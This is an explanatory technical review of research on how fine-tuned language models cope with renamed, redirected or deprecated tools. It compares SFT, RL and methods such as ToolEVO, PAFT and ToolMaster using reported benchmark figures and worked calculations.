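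One small change to a tool's name lowered the SFT model's score more than a complete renaming did. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, the model kept 95% of its score. When it became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the model kept 81%, and the share of its calls that failed rose from about 0.5% to 17.3%. This fits a token-level habit in which the model writes `get_` and then continues with the rest of the name it knows. However, equally small changes to two other tools lowered the score by less than 1%, so the habit did not apply everywhere.

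Lv and colleagues report one run in which the SFT model clearly uses an old tool name. The prompt lists `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the model calls `search_map_coordinates`, the name from its training. The server returns an error because no tool with that name is registered. The model then passes invented coordinates to the distance tool.

The strongest evidence for memory comes from tools that kept their familiar names but had new descriptions. In this test, `get_adult_cost_by_name` stays on the list, but its new description limits it to calculating service fees, and a new tool does its old job. The old tool, which is now forbidden, still returns a result, so the model gets no error. The table gives the reported rates of calls to the forbidden tool.

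| Forbidden tool | Untuned | SFT, 200 steps | SFT, 800 steps | RL, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7.9% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 6.4% |
| Coordinates | 1.7% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Adult ticket price | 1.6% | 37.9% | 23.4% | 4.8% |

The appendix does not give the denominator for these percentages, so they are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute rates. The untuned column is an important control because any model that has to calculate a distance tends to call a tool with a name like `calculate_distance_by_coords`, whether or not it has used the tool before. Training on these tools can explain only the calls the SFT model makes beyond the untuned model's rate, a difference of between 6 and 22 percentage points at step 800.

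Accuracy is a less direct measure of memory in this test. The SFT model's score fell from 82.3% to 40.8% when the price tool became a trap, a loss of about 365 tasks. The denominators that fit the paper's adaptation scores suggest that about 370 tasks involve that tool, so the model failed nearly all of them. The RL model also lost about 238 tasks, although it seldom called the forbidden tool, so some models must have avoided the old tool and still made mistakes with the new one.

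A model can also read the new description and fail to apply it. In one published example, the distance tool, according to its description, returns only the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, as a connection test. The model repeats this in its reasoning, calls the tool with those two cities' coordinates, and then reports the result as the distance between two other places.

The altered discount is perhaps the purest test of memory, because only a number in the tool's description changes, not its name or parameters. The adult price tool used to return half the original price, and now it returns a tenth. The SFT model scored 84% as high after this change as before it, compared with 95% for the untuned model and 101% for the RL model.

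In the printed example, the tool returns 18.8 and the model correctly writes that the original price is 18.8 / 0.1. It then gives the result as 94.0, with the right answer, 188, in brackets. Dividing by 0.2, the child price tool's factor in training, gives 94.0. Lv and colleagues say the model had reverted to the old factor of 0.5, but that would give 37.6. Either way, the wrong factor came from the training data, not the prompt.

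### The reinforcement-learning arm

The RL model trained with the same twelve tools as the SFT model but made far fewer calls to forbidden ones. Repeated exposure to a tool is therefore not enough to create a strong habit of calling it against its description. The RL model also responded much better to redirection. Its Active Exploration Score, where 1 means an immediate switch, was at least 0.99 for all three redirected tools, while the SFT model's was 0.32 or lower.

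That advantage depended on the tool's reply including instructions. When a tool returned an error without naming a replacement, the RL model scored 0.44, 0.52 and 0.15 on the three tools. The SFT model scored even lower, but the untuned model scored 0.33, 0.80 and 0.58, beating the RL model on two of the three. When a tool returned nothing, the RL and SFT models kept almost the same share of their accuracy.

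RL did not prevent every kind of memory of the training tools either. In one test, the researchers swapped the tools' inputs and outputs, so that a tool that had turned a telephone number into a name now turned a name into a telephone number. The prompt described the swap correctly. Both trained models kept 48% of their scores, compared with 69% for the untuned model, and both often planned as though the tools still worked the old way.

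This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. During RL the model received basic error codes when its calls failed, while the SFT trajectories contained no errors, so only the RL model had practice with them. The learning rate was also 30 times higher for SFT (3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>) than for RL (10<sup>−6</sup>), and RL's smaller updates may have left more of the original model intact. Other RL studies provide more direct evidence.

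Lv and colleagues checked whether their artificial server had caused the patterns they found. They replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap, retrained both models on the service's replies and found the same patterns.

### Whether more training makes it worse

In the summary table for SFT from Lv and colleagues, the loss when a familiar name is a trap falls from 67.7% after 200 steps to 53.9% after 400, 51.3% after 600 and 50.4% after 800. This suggests that robustness improves as training goes on, although Lv and colleagues say it declines.

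These figures match the appendix results for the adult price tool alone, and they are percentages of each model's own baseline. In percentage points of accuracy, the loss hardly changed, from 44.4 after 200 steps to 41.5 after 800. Averaged over the three tools, the untuned model kept 71% of its score, while the SFT model kept 53% after 200 steps and 61% after 800. Most of the harm had appeared by the first checkpoint, and part of it then receded.

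The altered discount supports the claim better. For adult tickets, the SFT model scored 111% of its baseline after 200 steps and 84% after 800. The 200-step model also scored above its baseline after some harmless changes, so that baseline may be too low, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The claim also fits the RL model. When a familiar name was used as a trap, the average share of its ability that the model retained after the description changed fell from 89% at 40 training steps to 75% at 280. Its raw accuracy on the same test rose from 48% to 69% because it was getting better at everything else, so a developer would still prefer the later model. These are single training runs, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

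### Training for trust and training for memory

Some developers have deliberately trained models to trust the prompt. Gorilla, a project from 2023, used what *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls "retrieval-aware training" to fine-tune models to call programming interfaces. The training prompts include retrieved documentation, so the model learns to base its calls on that text and can follow the documentation when it changes. This use of SFT was a remedy for outdated memory, but trusting the prompt becomes a liability when the documentation itself is out of date.

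*Internalizing Tool Knowledge* has the opposite aim. It assumes a fixed, mature set of tools and examines whether training can put their descriptions into the weights, so that the model can plan without them in its prompt. This would shorten the prompt considerably on every run. But a developer could not then correct an outdated tool description by editing the prompt, unless the model had also learned to let the prompt override its memory.

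Training may also create such memory by accident. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026), a blog post, describes a problem with Pi, a program for running coding agents. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added nonexistent fields, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the edit text was correct.

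Ronacher suggests that Anthropic trains its newer models in its own coding agent, Claude Code, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat layout with an optional extra field, and the program silently discards fields it does not recognise. A model trained in that setting could learn that an edit often has an extra field, and it would not be penalised for inventing one. Ronacher presents this as a hypothesis because outsiders cannot inspect the models or their training.

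The account is anecdotal, and the fault appeared under narrow conditions. A fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce it. Continuing one user's long session made Opus 4.8 fail about 20% of the time, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. Turning on a strict mode for tool calls, which probably prevents the model from writing fields outside the definition, eliminated the failures. None of the OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested showed the same regression.

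Even so, it is a useful example because Pi's description matched its server, so too much trust in the prompt could not have caused these errors. If the hypothesis is right, the models trusted the prompt too little.

### What "overconfidence" would mean as a measurement

Chen and colleagues use "extreme confidence" to describe persistence they observed. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so a repeated `LoadDB` shows only that its tokens ranked first at each step, whether with a probability of 0.4 or 0.999.

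In statistics, a forecaster is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. A high probability for the first `LoadDB` call is reasonable, since the description is all the evidence the model has. After the deprecation error, the same call has almost no chance of working, so a high probability is overconfident. The change in probability after the error is therefore more informative than either probability alone.

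To measure P, the probability of the old call, a tester stops a run just before the model writes the thought that precedes its second call. The thought largely determines the call, so the tester samples perhaps 100 thoughts. After each one, the tester calculates the probability that the model writes `LoadDB` by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell the name. P is the average over the thoughts. The tester then does the same for the first call, before the error. Token probabilities are available for open models but may not be for commercial services.

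Log-odds make the two values easier to compare:

ℓ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Counting repeated calls would not distinguish two hypothetical models that both tend to repeat the old call after an error, but for different reasons. In the first, P falls from 0.999 to 0.70 after the error, so ℓ falls from 6.9 to 0.8. This model responds strongly to the error but was so certain beforehand that the old call is still the most likely, which is overconfidence as Chen and colleagues describe it. In the second, P falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and ℓ only from 2.2 to 1.4. This model was less certain to begin with and hardly responds to the error, which is closer to the open-loop behaviour that Lv and colleagues propose.

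The tester also needs to control for copying by repeating the measurement with Gumaan's neutral acknowledgement in place of the deprecation error. Comparing the two results shows how much of the change comes from the error message.

The same quantity can divide trust from memory. Let ℓ<sub>old</sub> be the log-odds of `LoadDB` as the first call when the prompt describes it, and ℓ<sub>new</sub> the log-odds when the prompt describes `Init_DB` instead. Then

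influence of the description = (ℓ<sub>old</sub> − ℓ<sub>new</sub>) / 2

pull towards `LoadDB` regardless of the description = (ℓ<sub>old</sub> + ℓ<sub>new</sub>) / 2

Suppose an untuned model calls `LoadDB` with probability 0.97 under the old description and 0.01 under the new one. Its description influence is 4.0 and its pull is −0.6. If static SFT changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.30, the influence falls to 2.4 and the pull rises to 1.5. In this example, fine-tuning makes the model rely less on its prompt, although it looks slightly more confident under the old description. ToolQA-D supplies only the old description, so it could not detect this reduced reliance.

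### Calibration in tool-using models

*MICE for CATs* (2025) addresses a related problem, estimating the probability that a particular tool call is correct. A simple estimate is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens. The paper trains a small estimator on this raw confidence together with features from inside the model. The estimator outperformed two strong baselines, by a growing margin as the penalty for wrong calls increased, with no increase in calibration error. Such an estimator would still have to learn that tools can change. If all its training calls came from servers that matched their descriptions, it would probably rate the first `LoadDB` call highly.

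In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence that models state in words. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one that answered directly, one prompted to use a tool and one trained by RL to use it. For questions that all three got wrong, they averaged each version's stated confidence in its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Tool | Direct answer | Prompted to use tool | RL for tool use |
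|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search tools made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and a code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the tools' feedback, since search returns noisy text that can seem to support almost any answer, whereas a program clearly runs or fails. They then trained search agents with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence, which cut calibration error by up to 68%.

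By this reasoning, a deprecation error should reduce confidence, because it is as definite as a failed program. It is unknown whether this happens after static SFT. The study's trained models had learned by RL, and it measured confidence in final answers. A model might report low confidence in its answer and still repeat the same call.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would give a statically trained model an outdated description of tools that were absent from its training. The model could not produce the old call from memory, because it would never have practised it. If it still repeated the call after a deprecation error, the reason would have to be trust in the prompt or copying from the context.

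None of the studies above does this. The closest is the medical test by Lv and colleagues, in which every tool is new. The SFT model kept 72% of its score there and the untuned model kept 91%, so static training impaired the use of unfamiliar tools. But the descriptions were accurate, so the test did not measure trust in outdated ones.

ToolQA-D already contains what is needed for the experiment. Chen and colleagues could train one copy of Llama3-8B on the `LoadDB` tools, as they did for static SFT, and a second copy on the `InitializeDatabase` tools, with a prompt that correctly describes those tools and a server that runs them. Both copies would be static models, trained without any deprecation errors. Both would then be tested with a prompt that describes `LoadDB` and a server that runs `Init_DB`.

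If trust in the prompt causes the repetition, both copies should repeat `LoadDB` about equally often, whereas if memory causes it, only the first copy should. The second copy might also call `InitializeDatabase`, which could come only from its training because the name appears in neither the test prompt nor the server's reply.

The experiment would need a few precautions:

- **Worked examples.** A second run without the outdated examples in the prompt, or with examples of unrelated tools, would show how much the model copies.
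- **Calls instead of scores.** Because the two changed sets of tools resemble each other, the second copy may find `Init_DB` easier to call correctly, which would raise its score without showing that it trusts the prompt any less.
- **The untuned model.** It should take the same test, to provide a baseline.

A program could classify the call after each deprecation error in all 1,430 test questions, which would give each copy's repetition rate a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points or less. Variation between training runs would add more uncertainty, so each copy would ideally be trained several times with different random seeds.

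The answer may also depend on how varied the training tools are. Data as varied as Yuan and colleagues' is harder to memorise, so static SFT on it could make the model rely less on memory of the training tools and more on the descriptions in the prompt. A third copy of the model, trained on many tools but none from ToolQA-D, would test this.

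## Training on trajectories in which tools change

Static SFT gives a model no practice with deprecation errors, so an obvious remedy is to add some to the training data. Chen and colleagues' ToolEVO runs the model on a server whose tools have changed and trains it on the runs that succeed. Lv and colleagues insert errors into clean recordings, followed by calls that recover from them. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaster, which trains a model to try out its tools before it starts the task.

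### ToolEVO: exploring a changed server

In ToolEVO, the prompt describes `LoadDB` but the server runs `InitializeDatabase`. The base model has to get past the deprecation errors by itself, and many of its attempts fail. To collect enough successes, Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible runs for each question. A node is a point in the task, and each branch from it is a thought and action that the model could write next. The search repeats four steps:

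1. It follows the highest-scoring branches down from the start until it reaches a node with no branches.
2. The model writes five possible next actions, and the server replies to each.
3. From one of the five new nodes, picked at random, the model continues to the end of the task. The run earns a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails.
4. The search passes the reward back along the path and updates the scores.

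The score in step 1 favours branches that have worked, but also gives a bonus to those the search has seldom tried:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 1.25 × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average reward so far from taking action a at node s, and P(s, a) is the probability the model gives that action. N(s) is the number of visits to node s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from it.

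Suppose the server has just rejected `LoadDB` and the search has visited this node four times. The model gives a second `LoadDB` call a probability of 0.8, but all three runs that began with that call failed, so its score is −1 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 2/4 = −0.5. The model gives `InitializeDatabase` a probability of only 0.05, and the search has not tried it yet. If Q starts at zero, its score is 1.25 × 0.05 × 2/1 = 0.125. The search therefore tries `InitializeDatabase` next, although the model gave it one-sixteenth the probability of `LoadDB`.

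This works only if the replacement is among the five candidates. If the model has a 5% chance of choosing the replacement in each sample, five samples include it only 23% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues grow 20 trees for every question, and if each tree samples five actions at this point, the chance that at least one tree includes the replacement is over 99%. If the chance per sample is only 1%, that figure is still 63%. The search can therefore find recoveries that the model would rarely produce in a single attempt.

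When a tool call fails, ToolEVO continues the same branch of the search, whereas earlier search methods for tool use backed up or stopped. It leaves the error message in the input and has the model write five attempts to explain and fix the problem, a step Chen and colleagues call self-reflection. The model being trained writes the reflections itself, so the method does not depend on a stronger model such as GPT-4.

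The model can also call `UpdateTool` during the search, as it can in the test. After this call in the coffee example, the prompt contains both the outdated description of `LoadDB` and a correct description of `InitializeDatabase`.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on a sample of its successful runs. They note failed runs could also be useful in preference training, which teaches a model to favour good runs over bad ones. They leave failed runs out to keep the comparison with static SFT fair.

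Deprecation errors are frequent in the resulting data. The coffee question needs four changed tools. If the model makes one rejected call, one correct call and one `UpdateTool` call for each, and then calls `Finish`, the run has 13 steps. Four of these (31%) come just after a deprecation error, compared with none in static data. The run is also close to the search's maximum depth of 15. A question with five changed tools would need 16 steps with the same pattern, so the training data probably contain few runs with many changes in which the model updated every description.

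The main advantage of ToolEVO is that every recovery has been tested on a real server. The runs also include the mistakes a model makes after it switches tools, such as putting the new filter in the wrong format. However, the method requires a great deal of computation, since 20 trees for each of roughly 12,000 training questions comes to about 240,000 trees for every model trained. The developer also needs a server whose tools they can change, which rules out most commercial services.

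### Removing parts of ToolEVO

The Llama version scored lower on the `Init_DB` server when Chen and colleagues removed `UpdateTool` or self-reflection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of Easy question, to show which were affected, with static SFT for comparison. The database questions are those about coffee, flights, Airbnb and Yelp.

| Version | Database questions | Other questions | All |
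|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToolEVO | 76.8 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| Without `UpdateTool` | 68.5 | 38.0 | 55.4 |
| Without self-reflection | 44.5 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Static SFT | 15.3 | 27.3 | 20.4 |

Removing self-reflection lowers scores by 32 points on the database questions but only three on the others. This is probably because the database tools have some of the more awkward new formats, such as the numbered conditions of `DoFilter_OnDatabase`.

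Even this reduced version, which still includes reflection on deprecation errors, scores twice as high as static SFT. Learning to abandon a withdrawn tool therefore seems to help on its own, and learning to repair a faulty call adds a gain of about the same size.

`UpdateTool` matters more on Hard questions, where removing it lowers the score by 23%, compared with 10% on Easy ones. Hard questions may require calling the same tool more often, which would give the model more chances to reuse its summary. The effect varies between datasets. On Easy Airbnb questions, the score rose from 65 to 71 without `UpdateTool`, though with 100 questions this could easily be chance.

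The paper does not specify whether the researchers removed each part only while collecting data or also during the test, when a summary in the prompt would help directly. It also does not compare the tree search with sampling many independent runs and keeping the successes, which might give a developer much of the benefit with far simpler software.

### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning: editing clean recordings

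Lv and colleagues avoid the search. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), alters some of the clean trajectories a developer already has and mixes these with the unaltered ones. It makes three kinds of change.

The most relevant kind alters the server's replies. A clean recording has a call followed by a successful reply. PAFT inserts an unexpected reply after the call, then a corrected call, and only then the original successful reply. In the coffee example, the edited recording would run as follows:

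1. The model calls `LoadDB`.
2. An inserted reply directs it to `InitializeDatabase`.
3. An inserted call uses `InitializeDatabase` with `DatabaseName`.
4. The original reply reports that the coffee database has loaded.

The rest of the recording can stay as it was. No server has to run the new tool, because the reply in step 4 already exists.

PAFT's second kind of change inserts an unrecoverable error when no alternative tool is available and ends the recording with a refusal. The third rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms or small additions, so the model has to read the descriptions instead of relying on familiar names.

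Lv and colleagues tested the result on the hardest task from each of four groups. The table gives their results after 800 training steps. The first three columns show the change in accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on unchanged tools, and the last column shows how often the model correctly refused.

| Altered training data | Familiar tool now forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Inputs and outputs swapped | Refusals after a fatal error |
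|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Altered replies only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Training on altered replies alone nearly eliminates the loss from redirection, the case closest to an outdated description. Training on renamed tools helps little, and training on unrecoverable errors helps even less. This is good evidence that a model needs examples of the specific behavior it should learn, and that general variety in the data is a poor substitute. On the forbidden-tool test, however, renamed tools and altered replies each help, and the full mixture does much better than either.

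The best share of altered trajectories was 0.3, or about 1,800 of the 6,050 training samples. The loss was 6.9% on forbidden tools and 7.7% on redirection at a share of 0.2, and 5.3% and 7.8% at 0.4. Lv and colleagues suggest that too few altered samples leave some failures uncovered, while too many dilute the ordinary examples. The differences are small and appear to come from single training runs, so 0.3 is a sensible starting point rather than an established optimum.

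These results also help answer how many corrections a model needs, which the earlier toy calculation left open. Each task takes about three calls plus an answer. If every altered sample contains one inserted error, about 7% of the model's steps follow an error. That was enough in this small environment of twelve tools.

The sizes of the improvements are less certain than the table suggests, because the reported losses don't fully match the appendix. The 50.4% loss matches only for the adult ticket price tool. For redirection, the reported loss is 45.3%, but the appendix lists 41% for the same tool and an average of 30% over three tools. For swapped inputs and outputs, the appendix lists 52% instead of 28%. The improvement on redirection is large by any of these figures.

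*PALADIN* applies a similar idea on a larger scale. It inserts seven types of failure into trajectories from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. It then cuts each trajectory at the failure and has GPT-5 write a recovery. This produced more than 50,000 trajectories. A teacher model can write more varied recoveries than a fixed template can produce, but a recovery that looks right may not work on a real server.

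### ToolMaster: trying tools before using them

ToolMaster trains a model to test unfamiliar tools with sample inputs before starting a task. The model then uses what it has learned to plan and carry out the task.

The demonstrations come from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which is instructed to make an overall plan, run a phase of trial calls and correct any errors during the task itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 also checks the results, and Gao and colleagues keep only trajectories that solve the task and show all three behaviours. They fine-tune a smaller model on demonstrations drawn from 1,500 queries, then train it further by RL on 800 queries. The RL reward gives one point for following the format and one for a correct answer, but nothing for trial calls themselves, so the model has an incentive to make them only if they lead to better answers.

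In one published run, the model has to compare the lengths of two people's first names. It first tests a tool that extracts first names, confirms that it works, and then uses it for the rest of the task. A model trained with ToolRL, another RL method, invents a parameter called `output_format` on its first call. The server rejects the parameter and the model removes it, but three calls later the model makes the same mistake with a similar tool.

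The next table compares ToolMaster with the untrained models and with plain distillation, which is SFT on successful DeepSeek trajectories without a deliberate trial phase. TMDB tests models on queries to a film database, and ToolHop tests them on questions that need several tools in sequence. Both use tools that are not in the training data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, TMDB | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolHop | Qwen3-8B, TMDB | Qwen3-8B, ToolHop |
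|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 16.7 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Plain distillation | 65.0 | 27.4 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 45.0 |

Plain distillation improved both models on ToolHop but made them worse on TMDB. The TMDB drops, of four and nine points, are only suggestive. All the scores on that test are whole numbers, as they would be if it had 100 questions, and with that few questions chance could explain both drops. Chance could also explain ToolMaster's three-point gain for Qwen3-8B, but its 17-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain by chance.

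On TMDB, the distilled Qwen2.5-7B called 80% of the tools a task required, compared with 73% for the untrained model and 91% for ToolMaster. The distilled model still solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained one, so choosing tools was evidently not its main problem.

The comparison with distillation also mixes two changes, because ToolMaster adds both trial calls and RL. Gao and colleagues separate them on StableToolBench, whose tools are closer to the training data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4 without training, 61.5 after ToolMaster's two training stages with ordinary demonstrations, and 66.4 with the full ToolMaster method. Training without the trial-based demonstrations therefore produced about four fifths of the total gain.

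Trial calls may do more to reduce a model's reliance on tools it remembers from training. Gao and colleagues selected 330 ToolHop tasks that each needed a mixture of tools, some similar to those in training and some quite different. The model trained on ordinary demonstrations favoured the similar tools, whereas ToolMaster used tools at all levels of similarity about equally often. They attribute this sort of bias to overconfidence in tools that appear often in training. For example, a model may call a familiar `search` tool when the task needs a new one called `jokes_of_the_day`.

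None of these tests used outdated descriptions. A trial call to `LoadDB` before planning should help, because it would reveal that the server had withdrawn the tool. But the model would still have to act on the deprecation error, and a model that ignores such errors during a task might also ignore them during a trial.

### Whether the skill carries over to new kinds of change

A model could do well on these tests by learning the kinds of change it was trained on. ToolEVO's two changed servers share a renamed parameter and several formats, and less common tools also change in similar ways. `EdgeCheck`, which looks up the link between two people in a network, originally takes their names in separate fields, but on both changed servers it takes a single string with the names in square brackets. Both servers also add a parameter to `GetValue` that must be set to "True". So ToolEVO's success on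 `Init_DB` is strong evidence that it can handle new names, but weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of change.

Lv and colleagues kept the exact changes in their test out of the training data, but the categories overlap, since both PAFT's altered replies and the test include redirection to another tool. The swapped-input test is a better check because no part of PAFT trains on swapped tools. The loss there fell from 28.0% to 9.8%, nearly all of it due to the renamed tools. This is encouraging, though the starting figure is one of those that conflict with the appendix.

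Neither method was tested on tools that merge, which happens fairly often when a company simplifies its software. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents for household tasks in a text-based world with 13 tools, then merged these into five and updated the descriptions to match. Agents trained with one-line descriptions and minimal tool replies got much worse, although on the original tools they had done about as well as agents trained with fuller information, such as a list of the valid tools after each step. Adding that information only after training worked less well than training with it. A developer who edits trajectories should therefore consider what the tool replies contain as well as which tools change. However, a simulator can produce a perfect list of valid tools more easily than a real service can.

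Skills learned from failures in one field may also transfer poorly to others. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B on online-shopping tasks with inserted tool failures. The model's success rate under failures rose 6.3 points on new shopping tasks, but only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool calls. These gains were measured without the written recovery advice that the paper also tested in the prompt.

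### What the error message teaches

ToolEVO's deprecation errors and PAFT's redirections both name the replacement, so a model could just learn to call whatever tool is named after "please use". This rule would solve the coffee example, but it would be useless with an error that only reports that `LoadDB` no longer exists.

Lv and colleagues' test in which the error names no replacement would show whether PAFT has this weakness, but they do not report PAFT's result on it. PAFT also trains the model to refuse when a tool fails and nothing can replace it. The error message in that case is almost identical to the one in the test, so the model has to check its tool list to decide whether to continue or refuse. A model that had learned only to look for a replacement in the message would refuse tasks it could have completed.

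The right response can also be to try the same tool again, since a briefly overloaded server will often accept an identical call a moment later. For this reason, *Bench2Robust* trains on three situations: one where retrying can work, one where the model has to switch tools, and one where nothing will work. ToolEVO permanently withdraws all the tools it changes, and a model trained only on such cases might abandon a good tool after one temporary failure. A model that learns to follow every redirection would also follow a malicious one, and neither ToolEVO nor PAFT adds redirections that the model should ignore.

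Changes that produce no error are harder still. Xu and colleagues point out that in the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others. If a server switched from one to the other, the old call would still succeed but set the wrong priority. Trajectories in which the model recovers after an error message give it no practice at catching such a change. Developers would need trajectories in which the model reads back the stored result, notices the wrong priority and corrects it. ToolMaster's trial calls might reveal the change, but only if the model carefully compared the result with what it expected.

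### Extra calls and lost accuracy

Trying tools takes time. On StableToolBench, the ToolMaster version of Qwen2.5-7B made 5.8 calls per task, compared with 5.2 after plain distillation and 2.7 without training. The untrained model made fewer calls partly because it failed to finish complex tasks. The increase over distillation is modest, but a developer who pays for each call would notice it.

Side effects are a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues warn that trial calls may be unsafe with tools that modify data. Looking up a film twice is harmless, but a trial payment or a test message to a customer is not. Trial calls to such tools need a safe copy of the service, and that copy has to change along with the real one or the trial will give the wrong answer.

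ToolEVO and PAFT add calls mainly when something has changed. In the coffee example, ToolEVO takes 13 steps, while five would be enough with correct descriptions. The extra steps are worth taking because the task would otherwise fail, and most of them would disappear if the developer updated the prompt.

ToolEVO's training slightly reduced average performance on unchanged tools, which most calls will probably use, but the losses were uneven. On the unchanged server, the Llama version scored 88 on Easy coffee questions, compared with 100 for static SFT, and 69 on Easy flight questions, compared with 86. It did better than static SFT on some other sets, including Hard flight questions. Training on a mixture of changed and unchanged servers might recover the lost accuracy, though Chen and colleagues did not try it.

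Lv and colleagues do not report PAFT's accuracy on unchanged tools, so PAFT could have become worse at everything and still show a small loss relative to its own lower starting point. The results at different stages of training suggest that this did not happen. With a forbidden tool, PAFT's change in accuracy was +28.6% after 200 steps, +5.6% after 400, −2.5% after 600 and −4.1% after 800. If the reference is the ordinary SFT model at the same step, PAFT's accuracies were 84%, 85%, 80% and 79%, which are steady and close to the 82% that ordinary SFT reached on unchanged tools. On that reading, the large gain at 200 steps is mostly due to the reference model's low accuracy at that step.

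*Bench2Robust* did measure performance without failures. Its 4-billion-parameter model solved 64.5% of shopping tasks after training, compared with 64.3% before, while its 8-billion-parameter model fell slightly, from 58.3% to 56.8%. Training on failures need not reduce ordinary performance, at least when the training also includes ordinary tasks.

### Choosing among the three

No study has compared ToolEVO, PAFT and ToolMaster on the same model and changed tools, so the choice among them depends on what a developer has available and how the current model fails.

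Editing recordings is the best place to start for most developers because it needs no server changes or search, and it produced a large improvement on redirection with perhaps 1,800 altered samples. Developers should vary the inserted errors more than Lv and colleagues report. Some errors should name the replacement, others should leave the model to find it, and a few should be temporary failures that call for a retry.

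ToolEVO is worth the extra effort if error analysis shows that the model switches to the new tool but then calls it incorrectly. Edited recordings usually go straight from an error to a perfect correction, so the model gets little practice recovering from a second or third mistake. It can get that practice on a server that the developer controls, which also shows whether each recovery works. It would make sense to try plain repeated sampling on the changed server before building ToolEVO's tree search, since nobody has shown that the search is necessary.

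ToolMaster suits a model that has to use many unfamiliar tools, or one that keeps choosing tools from its training data. It is most attractive when the tools only read data and calls take little time or money. It is the least direct remedy for a model that repeats `LoadDB` after a clear deprecation error, and a developer could expect it to help there only if its demonstrations included withdrawn tools.

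## Whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for its results instead of training it to copy recorded calls. A model that ignores a deprecation error will usually fail the task and lose the reward, so RL should teach it to act on the server's replies. But this works only if the training server sometimes withdraws a tool that the prompt still describes. If the server never changes, a model that always makes the described call can earn every reward, so RL favours the server rule over the description rule no more than SFT does.

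### How the reward affects a repeated call

Many of the studies below use an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the others:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens in attempt i more probable if A<sub>i</sub> is positive and less probable if it is negative.

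Suppose the coffee server has replaced `LoadDB`, the prompt still describes it, and the model makes eight attempts. Two switch to the new tool, answer correctly, and get a reward of 1. The other six repeat `LoadDB` and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the two successes and −0.58 for the six failures. Training then directly lowers the probability of repeating `LoadDB`, whereas SFT can lower it only by raising the probability of another call.

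The first `LoadDB` call appears in all eight attempts, so the pushes on it roughly cancel (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0). This makes sense, because the first call was reasonable and only repeating it was a mistake.

If all eight attempts repeat `LoadDB`, every reward is the same, so every advantage A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that switches away from `LoadDB` in only 1% of attempts would produce no switch in 92% of groups of eight. RL can therefore strengthen a response to deprecation errors that the model already shows occasionally, but it has trouble producing one that the model never shows.

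Even on an unchanged server, RL may do less harm than SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) cites two earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. This could explain why the RL model that Lv and colleagues trained kept the untuned model's tendency to switch tools when an error message named the replacement.

### The case that RL generalises better

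The best-known evidence for RL comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. For each of two tasks, they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one rule and tested it under another, which the prompt correctly described.

In the first task, the model combines the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model navigates city streets, choosing among compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Each task has a text version and an image version.

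Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the new rule.

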